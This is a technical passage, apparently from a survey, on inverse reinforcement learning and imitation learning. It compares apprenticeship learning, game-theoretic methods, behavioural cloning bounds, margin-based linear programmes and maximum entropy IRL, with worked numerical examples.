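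Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the reward weights. They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the learned policies reproduced all five. They remark that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", and mostly they do. For example, collisions get a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the driver who tries to hit other cars. In another style, the driver stays off the road on the right and returns to the right lane only to hit cars. The demonstrator was off the road 71% of the time and the learned policy 73%, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the verge (0.059 against 0.056). Other features, such as the distance to the nearest car, may explain this, but a reader who had only the weights could easily get this driver's preferences wrong.

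### The reward as an opponent's move

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a zero-sum game. One player picks a mixture of policies $\psi$, and the other picks the weights that make the mixture look worst next to the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big]$$

The game's value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then respond with a policy that is optimal for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

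*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as another way of playing such a game. The difference, according to the paper, is that the policy player gives the best possible reply in each round of Syed and Schapire's algorithm, while the reward player does so in Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" variant.

In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, all features start with equal weight. Each round, the learner plans a policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight from features on which that policy does well compared with the expert to those on which it does badly. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

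In each round of the game, the opponent chooses reward weights under which the learner's current policy does badly. These weights are not an estimate of what the expert wants, so a wrong reward can still be useful. It only has to correct a fault that the earlier rewards left in the policy.

The set of rewards the opponent can choose from also determines what the guarantee covers. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) points out that this set depends on how a method measures distance from the expert. A designer who picks a distance therefore also picks a class of rewards, perhaps without noticing. With Euclidean distance, the guarantee covers all weight vectors of length at most 1, which gave the bound of 1.27. If distance is instead the largest difference in any single feature, the guarantee covers weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and the bound for the late learner is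 0.9.

Syed and Schapire restrict the opponent further, to weights that are never negative. This assumes the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each matters. With this restriction, the learner can beat the expert. In the two-state world, suppose each step in A scores −1 on one feature and each step in B scores +1 on the other. The slow expert then has (−1.9, 8.1) and the prompt policy has (−1, 9). The prompt policy is better by 0.9 on both features, and therefore by 0.9 under any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Abbeel and Ng's mixture would have copied the expert's average slowness.

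In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and kept leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced this behaviour. The game-playing version drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It drove exactly the same way with no demonstrator, so the improvement came entirely from the signs of the features. This helps if the demonstrator is incompetent, but if he wanted to hit cars, the algorithm's policy is not what he wanted. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the algorithm then mimics the demonstrator again.

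*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument beyond weighted sums. It defines a moment as the expected total of a function along a run. If the learner matches the expert's moments for every function in a class that contains the true reward, it earns the same expected total reward as the expert. The class can be as rich as the set of functions a neural network can represent, as it is in adversarial imitation methods.

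### Copying the actions instead

All of this takes a lot of planning. Behavioural cloning avoids that planning by training a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, and it needs neither a reward nor access to the environment. The standard objection is that errors compound. A driving model that drifts a little reaches positions the expert never demonstrated, makes worse mistakes there and drifts further.

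Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cliff. One wrong action at the edge sends the agent to the bottom, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the run. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the learner's average error is 0.001 per step. If cloning measures that error on the expert's states, all of it can occur at the edge, where the learner may choose the wrong action 10% of the time. The learner then falls in one run out of ten and loses about 10 units per run on average. A learner that compares its own runs with the expert's would also count an error at every step after a fall. The same average error then allows a fall in only one run out of a thousand, for an average loss of 0.1 units.

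For a run of $T$ steps and an average error of $\epsilon$, Swamy and colleagues prove these upper bounds on the loss:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Loss at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own runs | The environment | $\epsilon T$ |
| Action values in the expert's states (includes cloning) | Recordings only | $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Action values in its own states | The environment and an expert who answers questions | $\epsilon c T$ |

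Here $c$ is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. The last row includes DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* still gives the difference between quadratic growth for cloning and linear growth for DAgger as the basic reason to let a learner interact with its environment.

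The table makes reward matching look slightly better than it is, because the same $\epsilon$ is harder to reach in some rows than in others. At the cliff, the reward matcher had to become a hundred times more reliable at the edge to get its error down to 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove that where mistakes can't be undone, a fixed rate of wrong actions can reduce total reward by an amount that grows with $T^2$, however the learner was trained. Reward matching may also require a much larger search. In a tree with two actions and 20 steps, the search covers over a million routes, while cloning involves 20 separate choices between two actions.

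Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the quadratic bound itself. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the action the expert took. This is already the usual loss in practice, including for language models. For an expert who never randomises, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

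$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the most that a run can pay, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The length of the run doesn't appear. If every step can pay up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly, as it does for DAgger at its best.

The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. The logarithmic loss summed over a run is the negative log-probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete runs. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same states, so the fraction $q$ of runs with a disagreement is the same whether we follow the expert's path or the learner's. The loss in reward is at most $qR$. At the cliff, a 10% chance of falling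 averages out to an error of only 0.001 per step over 100 steps, but it means a disagreement in one run out of ten.

The result has three conditions. First, the learner's policy class must contain the expert's policy. Second, the learner's policy must share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural networks do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. Third, the expert must be deterministic. With a random expert, the error generally shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with $T^2$, even for methods that can query the expert.

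Foster and colleagues trained clones on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, and found that longer runs didn't noticeably increase the loss. The loss did grow on a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complicated expert. Every clone had the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy, but nobody can guarantee this when the expert is human.

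### What a reward still adds

Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, IRL has no general advantage on long tasks, so any advantage has to come from the particular problem. They construct a world with two states and two actions in which every method, even one that knows the transitions and can question the expert, loses at least an amount proportional to $T/n$.

A reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions that each had a single reward. A policy has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward has only 64 weights, most of them zero. Their algorithm needed far fewer recordings to approach the expert's performance than the methods that copied actions. The comparison somewhat favoured their algorithm, because it received exactly the right features and one of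 the other methods acted at random in any cell it hadn't seen the expert visit. But the reward's simplicity is a sound explanation for the result, and newer theory supports it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the matching game with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy unique. They prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss is equivalent to playing this game with rewards of the form $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the log-policy reward that only restates behaviour. They also prove that, when transitions are deterministic, playing the game over a class of rewards is equivalent to cloning over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards. So in that setting the two approaches differ only in which policies they search.

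For rewards with $d$ weights and deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the mismatch between the learner's runs and the expert's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, provided that some reward in the class explains the expert. Cloning achieves the same rate when a policy formula with $d$ parameters fits the expert. Setting aside how much computation each method needs, they therefore recommend IRL when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the policy is simple but no reward in the class would produce it. Cloning might suit an expert who follows a habit that no longer serves any purpose. Their work is purely theoretical, and they say that experiments are still needed.

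A reward class also determines which differences the learner can ignore. The mixture that matched the slow expert had runs quite unlike the expert's, and a method that fits whole runs would count this as failure. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the difference does not affect the expected reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour confirm that when the true reward lies in the class, the matching game controls the loss directly, so the learner does not have to reproduce the full distribution of runs.

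The other case where IRL could help is when the learner cannot copy the expert, for example because a robot has weaker joints than its teacher or sees less of the scene. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) measures the factor by which a learner does worse than the best policy available to it. It finds that this factor grows with the length of the run for cloning with the logarithmic loss. A more robust version can limit the growth to roughly linear, but no objective that predicts one step at a time can do better than that.

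A learner that tries out its own policy can at least discover where it fails. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that IRL methods that improve the policy by local search can avoid compounding errors even when the learner can't reproduce the expert, if the policy class meets a structural condition. The paper compares such an expert to a tightrope walker. A learner with worse balance gains little from practising only on the rope, and the paper proves that it helps to also practise in states that the learner's own good policies can reach.

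## Choosing the reward with the largest margin

Abbeel and Ng use the reward only as a means to a good policy. Ng and Russell had wanted the reward itself, so they needed a reason to pick one reward from the feasible set over the others. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turns their "natural heuristics" for this choice into a linear programme.

### The linear programme

Their first algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner knows the transitions and the expert's action $a_E(s)$ in every state. In each state it takes the gap in Q-value between the expert's action and the best alternative. It adds up the gaps, subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards, and looks for the reward with the highest score:

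$$\max_r \; \sum_s \min_{a \neq a_E(s)} \big[ Q^{\pi_E}(s, a_E(s)) - Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) \big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

The reward must also satisfy the optimality inequality in every state, and every payoff must lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. With one extra variable per state for the smallest gap, the problem is linear except for the absolute values, which are easy to handle, so standard software solves it quickly.

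The first term favours rewards that clearly separate what the expert did from what it could have done. The second favours simple rewards. The Gradient compares it to regularisation in supervised learning because it encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states. Both preferences are reasonable, but the expert's behaviour doesn't imply either of them. An expert may choose carefully between options that hardly differ, and it may care a little about every state.

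In the two-state world with payoffs between −1 and 1, the gap is $0.9(y-x)$ in each state, so the programme maximises

$$1.8\,(y - x) - \lambda\,(|x| + |y|)$$

Lowering $x$ from 0 to −1 adds 1.8 to the first term and $\lambda$ to the penalty, and so does raising $y$ from 0 to 1. The chosen reward is therefore (−1, 1) for any $\lambda$ below 1.8 and (0, 0) for any $\lambda$ above 1.8. The reward (0, 1) gives the same preference as (−1, 1) with a single non-zero payoff, but it is not chosen because its gap is half as big, so the penalty doesn't produce a sparse reward here.

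The sudden jump to zero is a general feature. Doubling a reward doubles both its gaps and its penalty, so scaling up any reward with a positive score raises that score until the reward hits the bound. The bound $r_{\max}$ therefore sets only the scale of the answer.

The penalty weight matters more, as a slightly larger world shows. Put a third state C beyond B, let the actions be "left" and "right" along this corridor, with a wall at each end, and suppose the expert always goes right. If the payoffs are $x$, $y$ and $z$, the gaps add up to $-1.8x - 1.62y + 3.42z$, and the answer depends on $\lambda$:

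| Penalty weight | Reward in A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Below 1.62 | −1, −1, 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1.8 to 3.42 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Above 3.42 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only C really gives a reward, the first and third rows are right up to a shift and a rescaling, and the second is wrong. But the expert's behaviour is equally consistent with the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1). If somebody locked the door to C, an expert with the first of these rewards would settle in B, and one with the second would stay in A. The learner would go to B if $\lambda$ were between 1.62 and 1.8, and would otherwise be indifferent between A and B. The programme's prediction once C is locked therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the designer picked.

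### Setting and interpreting the penalty

Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper, reports that Ng and Russell noticed the jump to zero, which makes a weight just below it the natural choice. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a formula for a weight at which the reward is certain to be zero. This critical weight is the largest absolute slope of the total gap with respect to any one state's payoff, measured where all payoffs are zero. In the corridor it is 3.42, the value for state C. If the total gap has a kink at zero, several sets of slopes are possible, and the formula uses the set whose largest entry is smallest. Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor $\gamma$, so their formula gives 3.8 for the corridor. They provide code that approximates the critical weight by repeatedly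 halving an interval.

This is useful for anyone who wants the simplest non-zero reward. It doesn't explain why the expert's reward should be simple.

In the Bayesian framework of Ramachandran and Amir, one would have to make two assumptions for Ng and Russell's programme to return the most probable reward. The first is a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $\exp(-\lambda \sum_s |r(s)|)$, under which most payoffs are likely to be near zero and a few large. The second is that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour is proportional to the exponential of the total gap. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant, the total gap minus the penalty, which is what the programme maximises.

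The likelihood is the weaker half of this argument. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of the expert's action levels off near 1 as the gap grows, so a very large gap explains the behaviour little better than a moderate one. With one observation in each state, $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the most probable rewards in the two-state world have $y - x = 1.06$, whereas the linear programme goes to the bound and returns a difference of 2. The Laplace reading thus supports recovery only if one accepts both the prior and an odd likelihood. Junca and Leiva (2025) also use the penalty to express belief, adding a regularisation term for prior beliefs about the structure of the expert's costs. They show that apprenticeship learning is the special case without that term.

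Experiments have mostly used rewards that suit the penalty. Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small finite and continuous problems, including a grid world and the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Only one state in the grid had a reward, and the estimate became simpler as they raised the penalty. This is a fair demonstration of the penalty, but it doesn't test how the penalty performs when many states have rewards.

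Zhu and colleagues ran the programme on a 16 × 16 grid in 1.65 seconds. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states. The other 6% are presumably ties between optimal actions, since the constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, which is hard to interpret because adding a constant to a reward changes the similarity but not the behaviour.

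In Zhu and colleagues' second test, a snake chased a reward that jumped to a new cell whenever the snake reached it. They split the recording at the jumps, solved a relaxed programme for each piece, and located the rewards exactly. But each piece ends when the snake reaches its reward, so guessing that the reward was in the snake's last cell would presumably have worked too.

### When the expert loses a comparison

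A learner usually has recordings of the expert's behaviour rather than the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this case with a loop like the one Abbeel and Ng later used. It picks the feature weights that maximise the sum of the expert's leads over the policies on the list, counting any deficit double, whereas Abbeel and Ng maximise the smallest lead. According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell's loop runs until the designer is "satisfied".

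Their second algorithm, for very large state spaces, uses the same doubling. It checks the optimality inequality only in a sample of states, and it has to allow some violations because a few features can't express every reward.

Nothing in the problem requires the factor of two, and the result can depend heavily on it, as the previous section's slow expert shows. This expert, who waits one step before going to B, leads the policy of staying in A forever by $8.1(y-x)$ and trails the prompt policy by $0.9(y-x)$. With the deficit doubled, the total is $6.3(y-x)$. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the algorithm returns (−1, 1), the expert's true preference. Abbeel and Ng's criterion ended with equal payoffs for this expert.

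So adding up the leads can recover an imperfect expert's preferences, at least in this example. But any factor above 9 would also have led to equal payoffs, as would five copies of the prompt policy on the list. The loop adds another copy each time it returns (−1, 1), so unless the designer removes duplicates, the answer depends on when the designer is satisfied and stops the loop.

### What a margin protects against

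A better argument for margins comes from Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the transitions from data. A reward that only just satisfies the optimality inequality under the estimated transitions may violate it under the true ones. Their version of the programme therefore finds the smallest reward that gives every alternative action a gap of at least 1:

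$$\min_r \sum_s |r(s)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat P_E - \hat P_a)(I - \gamma \hat P_E)^{-1} r \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } a \neq a_E$$

The hats mark estimates. The 1 is arbitrary, since requiring a margin of 2 would only double the reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that constant margins are arbitrary in general.

Let $\beta$ be the largest gap that a reward can guarantee in every state when its absolute payoffs add up to 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any coefficient of the inequality. An error of $\varepsilon$ can change a gap by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the reward. Komanduru and Honorio show that the programme's reward has a size of at most $1/(\beta - \varepsilon)$, so every true gap is at least

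$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta - \varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta/2$, this is not negative and the expert's policy is optimal in the true world. If $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta/3$, every gap is at least 0.5 and the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

The proof also gives the best reason for penalising the size of the reward, which is that mistakes about the transitions distort the gaps less when the reward is smaller. This reason holds whether or not the expert's goals are simple.

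For $n$ states and $k$ actions, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to $\frac{n^2}{\beta^2}\log(nk)$. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a lower bound of order $n \log n$, which leaves a large gap between the two. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), the number of samples a related algorithm needed in practice also varied considerably with $\beta$.

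Komanduru and Honorio compared their programme with Ng and Russell's in random worlds with five or seven states. Given about as many samples as the theory requires, theirs found a valid reward in nearly every trial, and Ng and Russell's did so far less often. A likely reason is that Ng and Russell maximise the sum of the gaps, which can leave a gap of zero in some states, where the slightest error can make the reward invalid. But the experiments used a discount of 0.1, so the agents hardly planned ahead. At a discount of 0.9, the bound for five states requires about 70,000 times as many samples.

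With a strict margin, an agent that maximises the recovered reward must copy the expert, so the method achieves imitation. But a learner that already knows the expert's action in every state can imitate without a reward. The reward is therefore useful only for purposes beyond imitation, and the theorem does not cover recovery or transfer.

### A margin that grows with the mistake

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, ask for a large margin over policies that differ greatly from the expert's and a small one over policies that nearly match it. In the notation of the previous section, their method solves

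$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E + \xi \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) + L(\pi) \;\text{ for every policy } \pi$$

The loss $L(\pi)$ measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states it visits that the expert did not. The slack $\xi$ allows constraint violations, with a penalty weighted by $C$.

To see why the margin should vary, suppose a learner copies the prompt expert, except that whenever it is in A it has a 1% chance of staying there for another step. This lowers its return by only $0.009(y-x)$. A constant margin of 1 would require $y - x$ to be at least 110, and this minimum would grow without limit as the lapses became rarer. If $L$ instead counts wrong actions, discounted as usual, this learner's loss is 0.01. A $y - x$ of 1.11 is then enough for this learner and every other.

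The slack allows for experts who make mistakes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook that presents the method in nearly the same form, notes that Abbeel and Ng's criterion may return zero weights when no reward makes the expert best. With slack, the learner can still find an informative reward.

In each round of training, an ordinary route planner finds the best route under the current reward plus a bonus for departing from the expert's route. The algorithm then shifts the reward's weights towards features that the expert visited more often than the planner did. To keep the planner on the expert's route, the reward has to favour that route by enough to outweigh the bonus.

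Ratliff and colleagues also prove that if some weights achieve the full margin on every problem, the total loss over a series of $n$ planning problems grows only like $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the average loss tends to zero. They note that if the margin were the same for every wrong path, the bound would be much weaker and would worsen as the map grows.

The method was tested on routes for outdoor robots. Given one example path that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the satellite map. Given one that kept to the trees, it did the same. A classifier trained to predict the next step directly was right 70–85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Costs based on hand-labelled terrain also did worse than the learned costs, even though the person who labelled the terrain had already seen the learned cost maps.

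These results are evidence for a limited kind of transfer, to new maps with familiar terrain and the same robot. They aren't evidence that the method recovers a true reward, and Ratliff and colleagues don't claim that it does, describing it as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function".

### Experts with no clear winner

Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008, objected that often no reward makes noisy demonstrations clearly better than every alternative. For example, a driver might take the main road on 60% of trips and a side road on the other 40%. Under any reward, the driver's average lies between the rewards of the two roads, so always taking the better road does at least as well. No reward can therefore give this driver a positive margin over every alternative.

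Slack lets maximum margin planning return a reward anyway, but that reward depends on how the designer penalises slack. Suppose each trip is a separate demonstration, the loss for taking the other road is 1, and the penalty on large weights is negligible. If the slack penalty is proportional to the slack, the main road's reward is exactly 1 higher than the other road's, whether the driver takes the main road on 51%, 60% or 90% of trips. If the penalty grows with the square of the slack, as in Ratliff and colleagues' experiments, the difference is 0.2 for the 60% driver and 0.8 for the 90% driver. With either penalty, a planner that maximises the reward takes the main road every time.

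For a soft-optimal expert, these frequencies determine how much better one road is than the other. A linear penalty discards that information, and a squared penalty keeps some of it, but on a scale unrelated to how the driver chooses.

### Comparing the expert with bad behaviour

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use examples of bad behaviour to choose a reward. They first use recordings of the expert to estimate a convex set of rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal. They then pick the reward in this set that maximises the expert's margin over a policy known to be poor, such as one that acts at random. The zero reward gives a margin of zero, so they don't pick it if any reward in the set gives a positive margin.

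They prove that, under every reward in the estimated set, the expert is close to the best policy among those that don't stray too far from the expert's states and actions. For $N$ sufficiently long recordings, the expert's shortfall is of order $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$. The set includes the zero reward, so the theorem alone doesn't show that an agent trained on the chosen reward will behave well. Support for that comes from the comparison with bad behaviour and from experiments.

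In their experiments, Kim, Zhang and colleagues generated random worlds with ten states and two actions, and compared the occupancy measure optimal under the learned reward with the one optimal under the true reward. This comparison tests imitation, and their method generally did better on it than a maximum-likelihood alternative. But one action always had a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9, so the expert took the same action everywhere and never had to plan. A learned reward for copying the expert's action would have been enough to do well on this test.

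They leave transfer to future work, and the two-state world suggests it will be difficult. With unlimited recordings of the prompt expert and a random policy for comparison, their method gives a reward of 1 for staying in B, −1 for moving from A to B, and 0 for the actions the expert never took. Moving from A to B gets −1 because the random policy keeps returning to A and so makes that move more often than the expert, who makes it once.

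An agent that maximises this reward still behaves exactly like the expert. If the two actions swap effects, however, "stay" in B still gives a reward of 1 but now leads back to A. The agent then alternates between the states forever and gets a true reward of 4.7, while the expert would get 9.

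## Choosing the least committed explanation

Margin methods don't adequately explain the driver who takes the main road on 60% of trips. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the driver's behavior as a probability distribution over routes instead of looking for a single best route. Its learner matches the expert's feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's does, so it gets the same expected reward as the expert if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Among the distributions that match, it picks the most random, as measured by entropy.

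Different policies can match the same expert's discounted state visits. The slow expert of the earlier sections, who waits one step in A and then goes to B for good, has discounted visits of (1.9, 8.1) to the two states. Abbeel and Ng's mixture, which never leaves A in one run out of ten, has the same visits. So does an agent that takes the action towards B with probability 90% at every step, whether it is in A or B. Maximum entropy selects this last policy.

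### Deriving the policy

Most current work uses a version that Ziebart developed in 2010, which maximises causal entropy, the discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's action choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the full derivation. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E$$

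Give each constraint a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a vector $w$, and add the constraints to the objective:

$$\Lambda(\pi, w) = H(\pi) + w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big)$$

For a fixed $w$, $w \cdot \mu_E$ is constant, and $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ under the reward $w \cdot \phi$. Maximising over $\pi$ is therefore a planning problem with that reward and an entropy bonus. The multiplier on each feature acts as its reward weight, even though the original problem had no reward.

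We can solve the planning problem backwards. If the values of the next states are known, the learner picks probabilities $p_a$ in state $s$ to maximise $\sum_a p_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a p_a \log p_a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes each $p_a$ proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Substituting these probabilities back gives the value of the state, and the results are the soft Bellman equations and a softmax policy:

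$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

To find $w$, the learner substitutes the best policy into $\Lambda$ and minimises the resulting function, $g(w) = V_w(s_0) - w \cdot \mu_E$. Each policy gives a linear function of $w$, and $g$ is their maximum, so $g$ is convex and every local minimum is global. Its gradient is $\mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E$, which is zero exactly when the learner matches the expert.

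### The algorithm

1. Start with any weights, such as zeros.
2. Backward pass: solve the soft Bellman equations to get the policy for the current weights.
3. Forward pass: follow that policy from the starting state and add up the discounted features.
4. Add a small multiple of $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)$ to the weights, and repeat from step 2 until the difference is negligible.

In the two-state world, zero weights make both actions equally likely, which gives visits of (5.5, 4.5). The expert's visits are (1.9, 8.1), so the difference is (−3.6, 3.6). The algorithm therefore lowers the reward of A and raises that of B. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (−0.36, 0.36) and the learner heads towards B 66% of the time. The weights settle at (−1.22, 1.22), and the learner then heads towards B 90% of the time.

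A run that starts from (5, 5) ends at (3.78, 6.22) instead. Visits to A and B always add up to 10, so each step moves the two weights by opposite amounts and only the gap between them means anything. Solving the formula for the probability of the B-ward action gives that gap:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-0.9(y-x)/\alpha)} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y - x = \frac{\ln 9}{0.9}\,\alpha \approx 2.44\,\alpha$$

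The derivation set the temperature $\alpha$ to 1. At a temperature of 2, the same policy would require a gap of 4.88 instead of 2.44. So the entropy principle selects the 90% policy but not the size of the gap.

The reward also depends on the features. If each action in each state has its own feature, the expert's feature expectations are its whole occupancy measure, which already determines the action probabilities. Maximizing entropy then has no effect on which policy is selected, and the weights are determined only up to the potential shaping described earlier. The log-policy reward is one of the solutions.

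The maximum entropy method uses a probability distribution over trajectories and returns a single vector of reward weights. However, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes it as finding a distribution over reward functions, and Arora and Doshi introduce entropy methods in similar terms.

The recovered gap grows as the expert becomes more consistent. An expert who heads towards B 99% of the time gives a gap of 5.1α, and one who never errs gives no finite answer. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for sampling error in the expert's feature counts adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which keeps them finite. This penalty has the same form as Ng and Russell's, but its strength comes from uncertainty about the counts rather than a preference for simple rewards.

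### Paying for good luck

The 2008 paper maximises the entropy of whole trajectories instead of action choices. When transitions are deterministic, both approaches give the same result, and each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied that exponential by the probability of the trajectory's transitions. They presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

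Gleave and Toyer use an example like this one to show how the trajectory model can go wrong. A safe road leads to a town worth 1, but the travel time subtracts 1, for a total reward of 0. A shortcut reaches the town half the time, for a total of 1, and otherwise goes over a cliff, for −100. The safe trajectory has weight $e^0 = 1$, the successful shortcut has weight $0.5e^1 = 1.36$, and the fall has a weight of almost zero. The trajectory model therefore predicts that travellers take the shortcut on 58% of trips, although its expected reward is −49.5. The soft Bellman equations give the shortcut a probability of less than one in a billion billion.

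The trajectory model values a gamble at $\log \sum_{s'} p(s') \exp V(s')$, a smoothed maximum over outcomes, as if the traveller could choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of $\log 2$. The soft Bellman equations take the ordinary average over outcomes and use the smoothed maximum only for actions, which the traveller does choose. Gleave and Toyer also show that the entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions simply because their results are uncertain.

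This also affects inference. If a learner using the trajectory model saw everybody avoid the shortcut, it could not explain this by a larger penalty for falling, since the fall already has almost no weight. It would have to infer something else, such as that people enjoy the safe road.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) call the original argument for random transitions heuristic and replace it with a proof. They show that, among the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, the 2008 formula gives the one closest to the environment's own dynamics. The proof is sound, but the closest distribution can still change the odds of chance events, so the traveller's optimism remains. They also found, and Ziebart confirmed to them, that the published algorithm only approximates visit counts when transitions are random.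 In their experiments, exact counts produced better rewards.

### Why the most random policy?

Ziebart and colleagues justified their choice with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, we choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what we know, because choosing any other would mean assuming something extra. Arora and Doshi write that this distribution "makes minimal commitments beyond the constraints and is least wrong".

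The least committed explanation depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a first road before splitting. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. Boltzmann choice divides the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. They reasonably count this against Boltzmann choice, since routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. But maximum entropy is sensitive to how routes are counted. If the separate route had a traffic island that drivers could pass on either side, there would be four routes with 25% each. The separate road's share would rise from a third to a half, although nothing drivers care about would have changed.

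The principle also takes the features as given. For the slow expert, it predicts a 10% chance of error at every step, although the recording shows only one delay, at the start. The learner discarded the timing of that delay when it reduced the recording to visit counts.

Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence based on a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the expert's actions and loses $-\log p$ when the expert takes an action with forecast probability $p$. An adversary picks the true behaviour from all behaviours consistent with the data. The maximum entropy forecast minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected loss.

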